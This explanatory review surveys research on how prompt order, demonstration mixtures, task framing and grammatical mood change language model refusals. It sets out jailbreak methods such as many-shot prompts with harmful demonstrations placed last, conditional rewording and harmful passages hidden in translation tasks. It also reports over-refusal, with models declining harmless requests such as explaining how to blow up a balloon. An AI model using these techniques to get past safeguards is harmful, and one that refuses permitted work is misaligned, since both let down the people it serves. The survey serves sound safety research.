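# How prompt order and relevance framing affect language model refusals

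## What are prompt order, relevance framing and refusal?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer people. Part of this training is meant to make them respond to harmful requests with a refusal, which is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked.

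A model that refuses a direct request (one sent with no other text) sometimes answers the same request when other text surrounds it, when the parts of the prompt come in another order, or when the request looks like ordinary work. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Prompt order is the sequence in which instructions, documents, examples, earlier turns and the request appear. Relevance framing is wording or surrounding text that makes a request appear to belong to a legitimate task or topic.

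### The prompt as one sequence

A conversation appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives it as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Special marker tokens show where each message starts and who sent it. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

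OpenAI (2025) describes one such format for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Every message has one of five roles: system (general settings), developer (instructions from whoever built the application), user, assistant, and tool (the output of programs the model calls, such as a web search). The messages enter the sequence in order, and at each new turn the software feeds the earlier turns back in, including the model's replies. OpenAI ranks the roles, so a developer's instruction should override a user's if they conflict. The models learn to apply this ranking in training, but nothing in the sequence itself stops lower-ranked text from affecting the reply.

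The model then generates the reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the computation runs again. A refusal is generated in the same way as any other reply, and is more likely when the first words of an apology are more probable than the first words of an answer. Because the software usually picks with some randomness, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on another.

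Order matters in this computation because of causal attention. Attention is the operation that builds a representation of each token (a list of numbers that encodes what the token means in context) using information from other tokens. With causal attention, that information can come only from earlier tokens. If a user types a question and then pastes an article, the model represents the question without any information from the article, and processing the article doesn't change that representation. The model can, however, use the question when it represents the article. If the article comes first, the reverse holds.

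Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured the effect of prompt order on a harmless task, multiple-choice reading comprehension. They gave 21 causal models a passage, a question and four answer options, and changed only the order. The models averaged 69.3% correct with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which was close to their score with no passage at all. The gap was 6 to 7 points for short passages and over 20 for longer ones. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed almost no gap, but they also differ from chat models in other ways. Ok and Lee's interventions on the causal models are therefore better evidence of the cause. When they put the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. When they placed the passage after the options and then repeated the options, so that the second copy could draw on the passage, accuracy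 rose by 8.2 points.

The last token of the prompt can attend to everything before it, but this only partly repairs the damage, because the model has to match the passage to the options in a single step, using representations of the options that contain no information about the passage. Letting the models write out their reasoning first gave them more steps and roughly halved the gap.

All of this concerns correct answers. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, are among those who found that order also affects refusals.

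### How training produces refusals

A language model fresh from its first round of training only continues text. Developers teach it to refuse afterwards, usually in two stages.

In the first stage, supervised finetuning, the model trains on requests paired with the replies it should give. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the quantity that this training minimises:

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

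Here x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the example reply, y₍<ₜ₎ is the sequence of tokens before it, and π_θ is the probability that the model, with its current settings θ, assigns to that token. E is the average over a mixture of ordinary requests with helpful replies and harmful requests with refusals. The training makes each token of the example reply more probable, given the request and the earlier tokens. The paper cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples, yet the model then replied safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

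The other 95% of the mixture is there to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. In an experiment in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), five models trained on refusals alone soon refused nearly everything. Three of them refused more than 80% of harmless requests by the tenth training step, and the other two did by the thirtieth.

Even with a sensible mixture, a model may learn the wrong lesson from its examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the example refusals into a stock statement ("I'm unable to assist with that request") and the reason that follows it. When they finetuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on both parts together, it answered only 39% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When they finetuned it on the reasons alone, it answered 71%. Its compliance with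 harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set but rose from 2% to 6% on another. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and Kim and Kim attribute it to stock phrases that tie refusing to surface features of the wording. If they are right, the model may also answer harmful requests that lack those features.

The second stage is preference optimisation. The model trains on pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better, and learns to raise the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The better reply is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. Dai and Patel tested versions of one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, saved after each stage. They placed demonstrations (example requests with answers) before a harmful request. Adding harmless demonstrations made the version with only supervised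 training more likely to comply with the harmful request, but did not have this effect on the version saved after preference optimisation. Some developers use reinforcement learning for the second stage, in which a grading model scores the replies and training strengthens the ones that score well.

### Three manipulations and a harmless example

Studies of refusal change prompts in three ways that often get run together.

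One way to vary a prompt is to rearrange its parts while keeping every word. Another is to change the apparent purpose of the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two wordings of a technical question that ask for exactly the same information. OpenAI's o3 answered the first in full but refused the second, which sounds more like a plan to do harm. They attribute this to refusal training that centres on the intent a prompt seems to express. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, make a related distinction between a harmful task, whose aim is harmful whatever material comes with it, and a harmless task, such as translating or summarising, that a user applies to harmful material.

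The remaining manipulation works at the much smaller scale of the sentence. Local coherence is how well the next words fit the sentence or passage just before them. After "Store the bottle in a cool, dry", a model that predicts likely text will favour "place" over an apology because "place" fits the sentence. Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* that when a harmful prompt breaks off mid-sentence, models tend to refuse only after the sentence has ended.

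To see how prompt order and relevance framing differ, suppose someone has a short article about home safety and wants to know which household cleaners must not be mixed. Any model should answer this question.

| Version | What the model gets | What changed from the direct request | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | The question | Nothing (this is the direct request) | – |
| Before the article | The question, then the article | Added text after the question | The question's wording; the task of answering it |
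| After the article | The article, then the question | Added text before the question | The question's wording; the task of answering it |
| As a sentence to translate | An instruction to translate, then the question | The task | The question's wording |

Only the two versions with the article isolate prompt order, since they contain the same words. Even then, putting the question last both lets its tokens draw on the article and places it right next to the reply. Comparing either version with the question alone is harder to interpret, because the article adds length and a topic, and may contain the answer, which would let the model copy it instead of recalling it.

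In the translation version, the purpose is different, so a correct reply is the same question in another language, such as French, with no list of cleaners. This completes the task without giving the user any information about bleach. If the sentence were a harmful request, translating it would not be a refusal, but it would hardly help anyone either. Translating an article that already contains dangerous details is different because the reply then contains them too. Chu and colleagues study this situation.

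None of the four versions breaks off in mid-sentence, so local coherence plays no special part in them.

### How studies score refusals

Most studies report either the compliance rate, which is the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing, or the attack success rate, which is the share of jailbreak attempts whose output a judge counts as harmful. Either figure needs a matching one for harmless requests, since a model can look safe by refusing everything. One of the comparison models in *Olmo 3* (2025) refused 99.6% of a set of harmful jailbreak prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless prompts written in the same style. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) creates harmless prompts by filling the template of a harmful prompt with innocent words. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, often because the rewritten prompt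 still read as harmful.

The simplest way to score a reply is phrase matching, which searches it for stock expressions such as "I cannot". A validation test in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared phrase matching with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Phrase matching missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones, and counted them as compliance. It can also mistake compliance for refusal. Chu and colleagues describe replies that open with a stock apology, then say "however" and supply the harmful content.

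Judge models, which are language models or trained classifiers that label each reply, are more accurate than phrase matching. Researchers check a sample of their labels against human labels. In the same test of 200 replies, a trained judge was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for phrase matching, and it agreed with the human consensus about as closely as the human labellers agreed with each other. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller difference on another set of prompts, 96.3% for the classifier WildGuard and 90.0% for phrase matching. Both people and classifiers have difficulty labelling replies that partly comply.

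Studies can count partial replies differently because of how they define refusal as much as because of labelling errors. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and an on-topic reply without usable detail as a refusal. Dai and Patel compute compliance as one minus the share of refusals, so they would probably count an on-topic reply without usable detail as compliance, because the model never declined. Newer training makes such replies more common. Yuan and colleagues, for example, train models to give safe, general information where older models would have refused outright.

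A reply that does not refuse may still give no harmful help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automatic judges on several datasets, including one of 330 jailbreak replies that excluded explicit refusals. Human labellers counted only 73 of the 330 as successful jailbreaks. When one widely used judging method labelled a jailbreak successful, it was right 64.7% of the time. The best of the six judges reached 95.2% accuracy, although every dataset in the comparison came from a team that had also designed one of the judges.

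Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found the starkest gap between scoring methods. One of the attacks they tested translates harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. Phrase matching counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, while a judge model that looked for specific and convincing content counted it as successful in 2.7%. When they examined 50 final replies from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. As with the cleaners question, phrase matching scored these replies as jailbreaks. The models were small and the judge had not been validated by humans, but judging errors could not plausibly account for the gap between 2.7% and 96%.

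A high score also means little without the direct request for comparison. Putting harmless text before the request is a poor substitute because that text can itself change compliance. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) kept the final request identical and varied only the turn before it. The requests asked for a negative opinion about a class of institutions, which models often decline to give. Asking a harmless factual question first lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 complied with 29.8% of the requests when they were made directly, 0.3% after the harmless question, and 13.8% after it had refused a larger version of the same request. The earlier refusal therefore seems to raise compliance by 13.5 points when compared with the harmless question, even though compliance is 16 points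 lower than with the direct request.

The baseline also needs as many attempts as the altered prompt gets. Otherwise, a rearranged prompt that gets ten tries will look effective beside a direct request that gets one, even if the rearrangement does nothing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons like this. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without a jailbreak. Their judge model found no successes with one reply per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with 100 replies each.

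## Does the order of material in a prompt change refusals?

Most of what researchers know about order and refusals comes from prompts with many demonstrations. In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, a long prompt shows an assistant answering a series of harmful questions and ends with the one the attacker wants answered. The probability of a harmful answer rises with the number of demonstrations, following a power law, a result that *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicates on Llama-3.1-8B. Some larger models resist better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak attack success rate of 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3 with 256 demonstrations.

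Every demonstration in these prompts is harmful, so the cause of the effect is unclear. The model might learn that the assistant answers every request, or just that it answers harmful ones. Dai and Patel mixed harmful and harmless demonstrations to find out which, then arranged the same mixture in different orders.

### Mixing harmful and harmless demonstrations

Dai and Patel tested four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt was a conversation with demonstrations as its earlier turns and a harmful test query as its last. Harmful demonstrations contained a harmful request, and harmless ones contained an everyday request. The assistant complied in both, so the two kinds differed only in content. Dai and Patel ran each of 1,404 test queries from three public benchmarks with two random draws of demonstrations, and used the classifier WildGuard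 to label the replies.

Write N_b for the number of harmless demonstrations, N_h for the number of harmful ones, and P for the probability that the model complies with the test query. Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses:

- Under the total-count hypothesis, P depends only on N_b + N_h. Any answered request teaches the model to answer the next one.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, P depends only on N_h. The model already answers harmless requests, so further examples of this tell it nothing new.
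- Under the joint-count hypothesis, P depends on both numbers separately. Harmless demonstrations may raise compliance, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution. (Dilution in this sense is a fall in compliance, whatever happens to the model's attention.)

A test of the total-count hypothesis held the number of demonstrations fixed, at totals from 4 to 128, and varied only the share that were harmful. On Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. The hypothesis therefore fails for these three models, because it predicts that compliance depends only on the total number of demonstrations.

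Dai and Patel also reject the total-count hypothesis for GPT-OSS-20B, but on weaker evidence. That model's compliance stayed low whatever the mixture, and the result depended on which harmless demonstrations they used. When they used harmful requests rewritten as harmless ones with similar sentence structure, they could not reject the hypothesis at any size. The other three models gave the same result with these rewrites as with everyday chats, so they were probably reacting to the harmfulness of the demonstrations and not to their length or style.

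Dai and Patel tested the harmful-count hypothesis by holding the number of harmful demonstrations (N_h) at 8, 16 or 32 and adding harmless ones. Compliance fell clearly on Llama and Gemma and stayed roughly level on OLMo and GPT-OSS-20B. The harmless demonstrations always came first, so adding more of them did not push the harmful ones further from the query. But it did make the conversation longer, and Dai and Patel had no condition that added the same amount of meaningless text.

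### The size of the effect

To put a number on the effect, Dai and Patel fitted a logistic regression:

logit P = b₀ + b₁ log(N_h + 1) + b₂ log(N_b + 1)

The logit of P is log(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds of compliance. Regressions on yes-or-no outcomes use it because it can take any value, while P must stay between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to each count of demonstrations keeps the logarithm defined when that count is zero. Because the counts enter through logarithms, each extra demonstration matters less than the one before.

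The coefficient b₂ measures the effect of harmless demonstrations when the number of harmful ones stays the same. If the harmful-count hypothesis is right, b₂ should be about zero. A positive b₂ means amplification and a negative one means dilution.

Suppose a model complies with 50% of harmful queries when the prompt contains no harmless demonstrations. The odds of compliance are then 1, so the logit is 0. Adding 32 harmless demonstrations changes the logit by b₂ × ln 33, or about 3.50 × b₂. Llama's b₂ is −0.178, so its logit falls to −0.62 and its compliance rate falls to 1 / (1 + e^0.62), or about 35%. For the version of OLMo with only supervised finetuning, b₂ is +0.092, so the logit rises to 0.32 and the compliance rate rises to about 58%.

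| Model | b₂ | Result of adding 32 harmless demonstrations at 50% compliance | Dai and Patel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 35% | Dilution |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 33% | Dilution |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 53% | Slight amplification |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, supervised finetuning only | +0.092 | 58% | Amplification |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, after preference optimisation | −0.011 | 49% | Harmful-count not rejected |
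| OLMo-3.1-32B, final version | −0.012 | 49% | Harmful-count not rejected |

The percentages in the table are illustrations calculated from the formula, and they depend on the starting compliance rate. If Llama started at 10% compliance, the same 32 demonstrations would lower it to just under 6%. The effect of adding demonstrations also shrinks quickly. Going from 32 to 64 harmless demonstrations would lower Llama's compliance only from 35% to about 32%.

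In the three OLMo rows, the amplification disappeared after preference optimisation. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left it just as insensitive to harmless demonstrations. Dai and Patel could make this comparison only for OLMo because few developers release intermediate versions of their models. Preference optimisation introduces both new training data and a new method, so it is unclear from this comparison which of the two removed the effect.

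There is some evidence of dilution in commercial models too. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, using demonstrations they had altered to strengthen the attack. They present their results by the share of demonstrations that were harmful, but comparing two of their tables isolates the effect of the harmless ones. For text attacks on Gemini 3.5, the attack success rate was 37.6% with four harmful demonstrations alone and 30.1% with four harmless ones added. The rate was lower with the harmless demonstrations on all seven models, though the 0.6-point difference on GPT-5.4 was well within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues count refusal-style replies as safe evidence, so their harmless demonstrations may have influenced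 refusals more directly than Dai and Patel's ordinary chats did.

Dai and Patel also showed that a model can copy part of its demonstrations and still refuse. They began every demonstrated answer with the same short prefix and checked whether the model's reply repeated it. Llama copied the neutral prefix "Answer:" in 86.9% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never copied a prefix when it refused. An agreeable prefix raised compliance by 9 to 16 points on Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points on Gemma, perhaps because the prefix made the demonstrations look suspicious or unlike Gemma's normal answers.

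### The same demonstrations in a different order

The regression has no term for position, so it describes only the arrangement Dai and Patel used to fit it, with the harmless demonstrations first and the harmful ones next to the query. They then compared five arrangements of 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations: harmful last, harmful first, harmful in the middle, the two kinds alternating, and random order.

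On Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last, lower with alternating and random orders, and lowest when the harmful demonstrations came first or in the middle. The gap between harmful-last and harmful-first was about 35 points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. On GPT-OSS-20B, compliance differed by only a point or two across all five arrangements.

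Dai and Patel describe this as recency bias, meaning that material nearer the end of the prompt has more influence. In the middle arrangement, 16 harmless demonstrations separated the harmful ones from the query. Placing the harmful ones first doubled that to 32 but gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the effect fades quickly with distance.

The same balanced mixture of 64 demonstrations appears to weaken Llama's refusals when the harmful demonstrations come last and strengthen them when they come first. With no demonstrations, Llama complied with 33.8% of the test queries. It complied about 7 points more often with the harmful demonstrations last and, given the 19-point gap between the two orders, roughly 12 points less often with them first.

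When only 16 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1% of queries if the harmful ones came last and with between 22% and 32% in the other arrangements, against 22.4% for the direct request, so almost the whole effect depended on their position. With 48 harmful and 16 harmless demonstrations, compliance was higher when the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%). This is not clear evidence against a recency effect, because Dai and Patel alternated the two kinds only until one ran out and then appended the rest. The "alternating" prompt therefore ended with 32 harmful demonstrations in a row, much like the harmful-last prompt.

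Zhang and colleagues model a prompt as a body of evidence, in which each harmful demonstration adds to the log-odds of a harmful reply and each harmless one subtracts from them. If every demonstration of a given kind has the same weight, order should make no difference, but Dai and Patel found differences between arrangements. The model could fit their results if later demonstrations had more weight, but that extra weight would then need an explanation.

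Zhang and colleagues conclude that accumulated evidence matters and its placement does not. They base this on an experiment that spread the same demonstrations over several dialogue turns instead of putting them in a single turn. Attacks still succeeded more often as the number of harmful demonstrations increased, but the experiment never compared different orders of the same demonstrations, so it provides little evidence about placement.

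### Other tests of position

Chen and colleagues added one demonstration of a harmful request being refused to a many-shot prompt with 32 harmful demonstrations, and varied its position. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 63.5% without the refusal demonstration, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end.

The drop to 4.2% is hard to interpret because "the end" means after the target query, so the query is no longer the latest request and the last text before the reply is a refusal. Chen and colleagues explain the drop as a change in how the model represents the target query, but causal attention prevents later text from changing that representation. The comparison between the start and the middle is cleaner because both positions come before the query, and it also suggests a recency effect. The difference between these two positions appeared in all four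 combinations of attack and benchmark they tested, with gaps of 15 to 18 points.

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) had AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) complete between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks, such as listing files or checking an account balance, before a user made the same harmful request. They counted an agent as behaving safely if it neither carried out nor attempted the harmful action. Llama-3.1-8B behaved safely in 5.7% of cases when the harmful request came first, 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after twenty. All seven open models tested behaved safely more often after 20 tasks than after none, with increases of 9 to 52 percentage points.

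This fits the dilution that Dai and Patel found on Llama and Gemma, and is the opposite of what a general habit of compliance would produce. Sun and colleagues also replaced the agent's real replies to the ordinary tasks with short agreeable text. Llama-3.3-70B then behaved safely in 86% of cases after twenty tasks, compared with 62% when its real replies were in the conversation. However, moving a request later in a session also adds material before it, so these figures combine the effects of position, length and content. Jordan's experiment, in which one harmless question lowered compliance on nine commercial models, has the same limitation.

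*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of order by putting the same kind of filler text either before or after the description of a harmful agent task. As the filler grew, GPT-4.1-nano's and Grok 4 Fast's scores for completing the harmful task fell more slowly when the filler came first, which put the task description next to the reply. This could mean that refusals are weaker in that order, or that the models find the task easier to do. The models also got worse at harmless tasks as the filler grew, which favours the second explanation. The comparison of positions did not include refusal rates.

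Hadeliya and colleagues measured refusal rates with random filler placed after the task, and the rates for the two models moved in opposite directions. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks with no filler and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it, while Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell steeply from about 80%.

*AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026), a study of models as judges, is an apparent counterexample to recency. Sid-Ali asked two small models whether pieces of code were ready for use, after a conversation of 50 earlier verdicts. Five of these verdicts came from a mostly negative set, and the other 45 were evenly split. The five shifted the models' answers by about the same amount whether they were at the start of the conversation (36 points), at the end (39) or spread throughout (38). Sid-Ali concludes that position is irrelevant.

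But another experiment in the same paper undermines that conclusion. With 50 evenly split verdicts and no biased set, the same two models' answers to the same code questions shifted by 30 and 45 points, an average of about 38. The 45 balanced verdicts alone could therefore have produced the whole shift, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect of position.

The position of harmful text also seems to affect how well models recognise it. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), models generally identified harmful sentences best at the beginning of a prompt and worst at the end. Chu and colleagues found that the riskiest position for a harmful passage inside a supplied text varies by model. Neither result shows that harmful material is generally most effective when placed last. The evidence for a recency effect concerns demonstrations, and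 the strongest of it comes from one study of three open models.

### Order effects in harmless tasks

Order also matters when nothing in the prompt is harmful. In Ok and Lee's reading-comprehension experiments, models scored over 14 points higher when the passage came before the question than when it came after. This is the best-explained case because Ok and Lee tested competing explanations.

Copying the models' internal representations of the answer options from the passage-first prompt into the passage-last prompt raised accuracy by 6.0 points. This is consistent with causal attention having kept information about the passage out of the options when the passage came last. Ok and Lee found less support for two other explanations. If the gap arose because models see the passage-first format more often in training, models trained to follow instructions should show a larger gap than their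 counterparts without that training, but the gaps were almost identical (14.1 and 14.7 points). Showing the models five examples of the passage-last order also raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Forgetting the options after a long passage seems an unlikely cause too, because the models recalled them slightly better when the passage came last.

The effect also appears in larger models and with free-form answers. Gemini 3 Flash showed a gap of 11.8 points, which shrank to 2.0 when it reasoned step by step before answering. In a test with free-form answers and several distracting passages, ten open models scored about 15 points higher when the passages came before the question.

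By the same mechanism, only text placed before a harmful request can change how the model represents it, so framing might work better before the request than after it. However, Ok and Lee measured accuracy, and their result does not show whether refusals follow the same pattern. Their task is so sensitive to order because the model must match options against a passage, which recognising a harmful request may not require.

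Causal attention alone does not explain Dai and Patel's result either. The query came last in all five of their arrangements, so the model could attend to every demonstration when processing it. Something else must give the nearest demonstrations more weight.

In *RIFT*, Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026) tested another kind of order, the order in which a model has to work through the material. They gave six open models lists of 10 to 300 trivia questions, with an instruction after each question saying which to answer next. The instructions led straight down the list in the linear version and back and forth in the jumping version, while the questions stayed the same.

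| Model | One question at a time | Linear list | Jumping list |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning version) | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-30B (standard version) | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |

Across the six models, between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers came from answering the wrong question. The models clearly lost track of which question they were answering, though the scoring exaggerates the drop in accuracy. It compares the answers with the correct ones position by position, so one skipped question can cause every later answer to be marked wrong.

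*RIFT* shows how reordering can produce something that looks like a refusal, but it contains no harmful requests and so cannot show that reordering weakens refusals. In one example, gpt-oss-20b lost track of a list of trivia questions, reasoned that the task was impossible and replied that it was unable to comply. Phrase matching would count that reply as a refusal, although it was unrelated to safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals in their very long prompts had similar causes.

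## Does presenting a request as part of an ordinary task change refusals?

Chu and colleagues distinguish refusing a task from refusing content, that is, declining a harmless task because the supplied material is harmful. A model that judges only tasks will translate any letter, while one that also judges content may translate a letter to a landlord but decline one that explains how to make a weapon. The code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters similarly requires members to turn down texts that could harm the public interest.

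Models may get little practice at judging content. Chu and colleagues read 500 samples from hh-rlhf, a large public dataset for safety training, and found none that resembled a translation request.

### Harmful passages in harmless tasks

Chu and colleagues measured how often models carry on with a harmless task when the material is harmful. They had a model without safety restrictions write answers to harmful questions and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation tool, an automatic classifier, flagged as harmful. They paired each of these passages with nine harmless tasks, sent every pair to nine models and ran the replies through the same classifier. The harmful-response rate is the share of passages for which the classifier flagged the reply.

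| Main source of the reply's content | Task | Average harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied passage | Translating | 51.2% |
| The supplied passage | Summarising | 40.0% |
| The supplied passage | Polishing | 31.9% |
| The passage and the model's own knowledge | Explaining | 35.2% |
| The passage and the model's own knowledge | Writing a story | 32.5% |
| The passage and the model's own knowledge | Extending the text | 26.8% |
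| Mostly the model's own knowledge | Dissemination | 14.5% |
| Mostly the model's own knowledge | Writing in a given style | 9.5% |
| Mostly the model's own knowledge | Writing on the same topic | 7.1% |

The rate of harmful replies varied almost as much between models as between tasks. Across all nine tasks, it was 43.8% for Qwen3 and 4.3% for Llama 3. On translation alone, Qwen3 reached 95.6%. Newer models were not reliably safer, since GPT-5.2 had a rate of 35.5% and the older GPT-4 Turbo 21.7%. The passage's subject also made a difference, with a passage of graphic violence leading to harmful replies in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for a hateful passage.

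Chu and colleagues did not ask the nine models the original harmful questions directly, so the 51.2% cannot show how much an ordinary task weakens refusals. The ranking of tasks also depends partly on the scoring. The classifier will usually flag a faithful translation of a harmful passage, but it will flag a new text on the same topic only if the model adds something harmful. The harmful translations, summaries and polished texts scored above 4.9 out of 5 for how closely they followed the supplied passage, while harmful replies in the style and topic tasks scored about 3.

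A translation also gives the user less new information than an answer to a direct request would, because the user already has the passage. Chu and colleagues point out that a translation can still make the material available to readers of another language.

A smaller experiment kept the task nearly constant. Chu and colleagues asked six models to write posts about a fictional character, using either a supplied passage alone or the passage and the model's own knowledge. The passage-only version raised the harmful-response rate on four models, by 8.5 points (Gemma) to 31.9 points (GPT-4 Turbo). Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced no harmful posts in either version. Chu and colleagues infer that models screen their own knowledge more strictly than text from users. A simpler explanation is that a model limited to a harmful passage has to repeat it.

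The experiment showed no over-refusal, but this is weak evidence that models avoid it, because every passage in the dataset was seriously harmful. A historian or a content moderator may have a good reason to want an exact translation of a hateful text, and the experiment did not test whether models can distinguish such requests from harmful ones.

### Where the harmful passage sits

Chu and colleagues also placed one hateful passage among four harmless ones, varied its position, and asked for a translation of the whole text. People labelled the replies because the classifier became unreliable on mixed texts.

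Llama 3 gave harmful replies most often (80.0%) when the harmful passage came third of five, and Llama 2 did so most often (51.1%) when it came fourth. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer harmful replies with the passage in the middle than at the beginning because they tended to leave the middle passages out of the translation, not because they refused more often. Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo gave the fewest harmful replies when the passage came last.

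This differs from the recency bias in Dai and Patel's experiments, where harmful demonstrations had the most influence at the end. The reason may be that the two kinds of material have different roles in the prompt. Being close to the reply could strengthen a demonstration, which shows the model how to reply, but could make a harmful passage easier for the model to detect. This explanation is uncertain, because the earlier study of long inputs found that models were worst at identifying harmful sentences at the end of a prompt.

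The share of harmful text had a more consistent effect. In texts made of ten passages, cutting the harmful share from 100% to 10% raised the harmful-response rate by 29 to 49 percentage points on Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The harmless passages included ordinary news text that gave the harmful one no legitimate purpose, so relevance framing is not needed to explain this result. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was also 30 points higher with five copies of the same harmful passage than with five different ones.

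### Telling the model to check for harm first

In another test, Chu and colleagues told the models to check the supplied text for harm before translating it. The harmful-response rate fell below 5% on five of the six models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had translated every hateful passage, it fell to 27.7%. Telling the models to skip the check made little difference on most of them, which suggests they were not checking by default. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo, where the rate rose by 23.4 percentage points.

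When the models did check for harmful content, their actions matched their verdicts more than 93.5% of the time. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harmful content but often don't do so during a routine task, making them "unwitting accomplices".

However, the instruction both makes the model examine the text and implies that declining is acceptable. A model that had already recognised the harm might refuse only once the prompt gave it that option. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), a study of research ethics, similarly notes, based on earlier work, that recognising a harmful request and responding to it appropriately are not necessarily the same ability.

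### Grammatical form

Turning a request into part of an ordinary task usually changes its grammar. For example, a command may become a question or a remark about a hypothetical case. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that such changes affect refusals even when the request's content stays the same.

Researchers started with 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, all phrased as commands, and had a model rewrite each one in seven other grammatical forms. They did the same with 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. They then tried every version of each harmful request, including the original command, ten times on each of 16 open models, and counted a version as successful if at least one reply was harmful. The conditional form was the most successful on every model. Its attack success rate was higher than that of commands by 15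 percentage points on Tulu-3 70B, the smallest gap, and by 71 on Apertus 8B, the largest. In three model families, the gap was wider for the larger model.

For one small model, Gemma-2 2B, Klerings and colleagues report refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with one reply to each:

| Form of the request | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 100% | 25% |
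| Statement | 98% | 30% |
| Passive question | 90% | 8% |
| Present-tense question | 89% | 16% |
| Future-tense question | 88% | 16% |
| Past-tense question | 83% | 17% |
| Noun phrase | 79% | 13% |
| Conditional | 76% | 8% |

Models refused harmful requests most often when they were phrased as commands or statements, but these phrasings also led to the most over-refusal. A model tested only on commands would therefore look safer, and more prone to over-refusal, than it is with other wording. Commands do not cause refusals by themselves, since three models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday requests phrased as commands.

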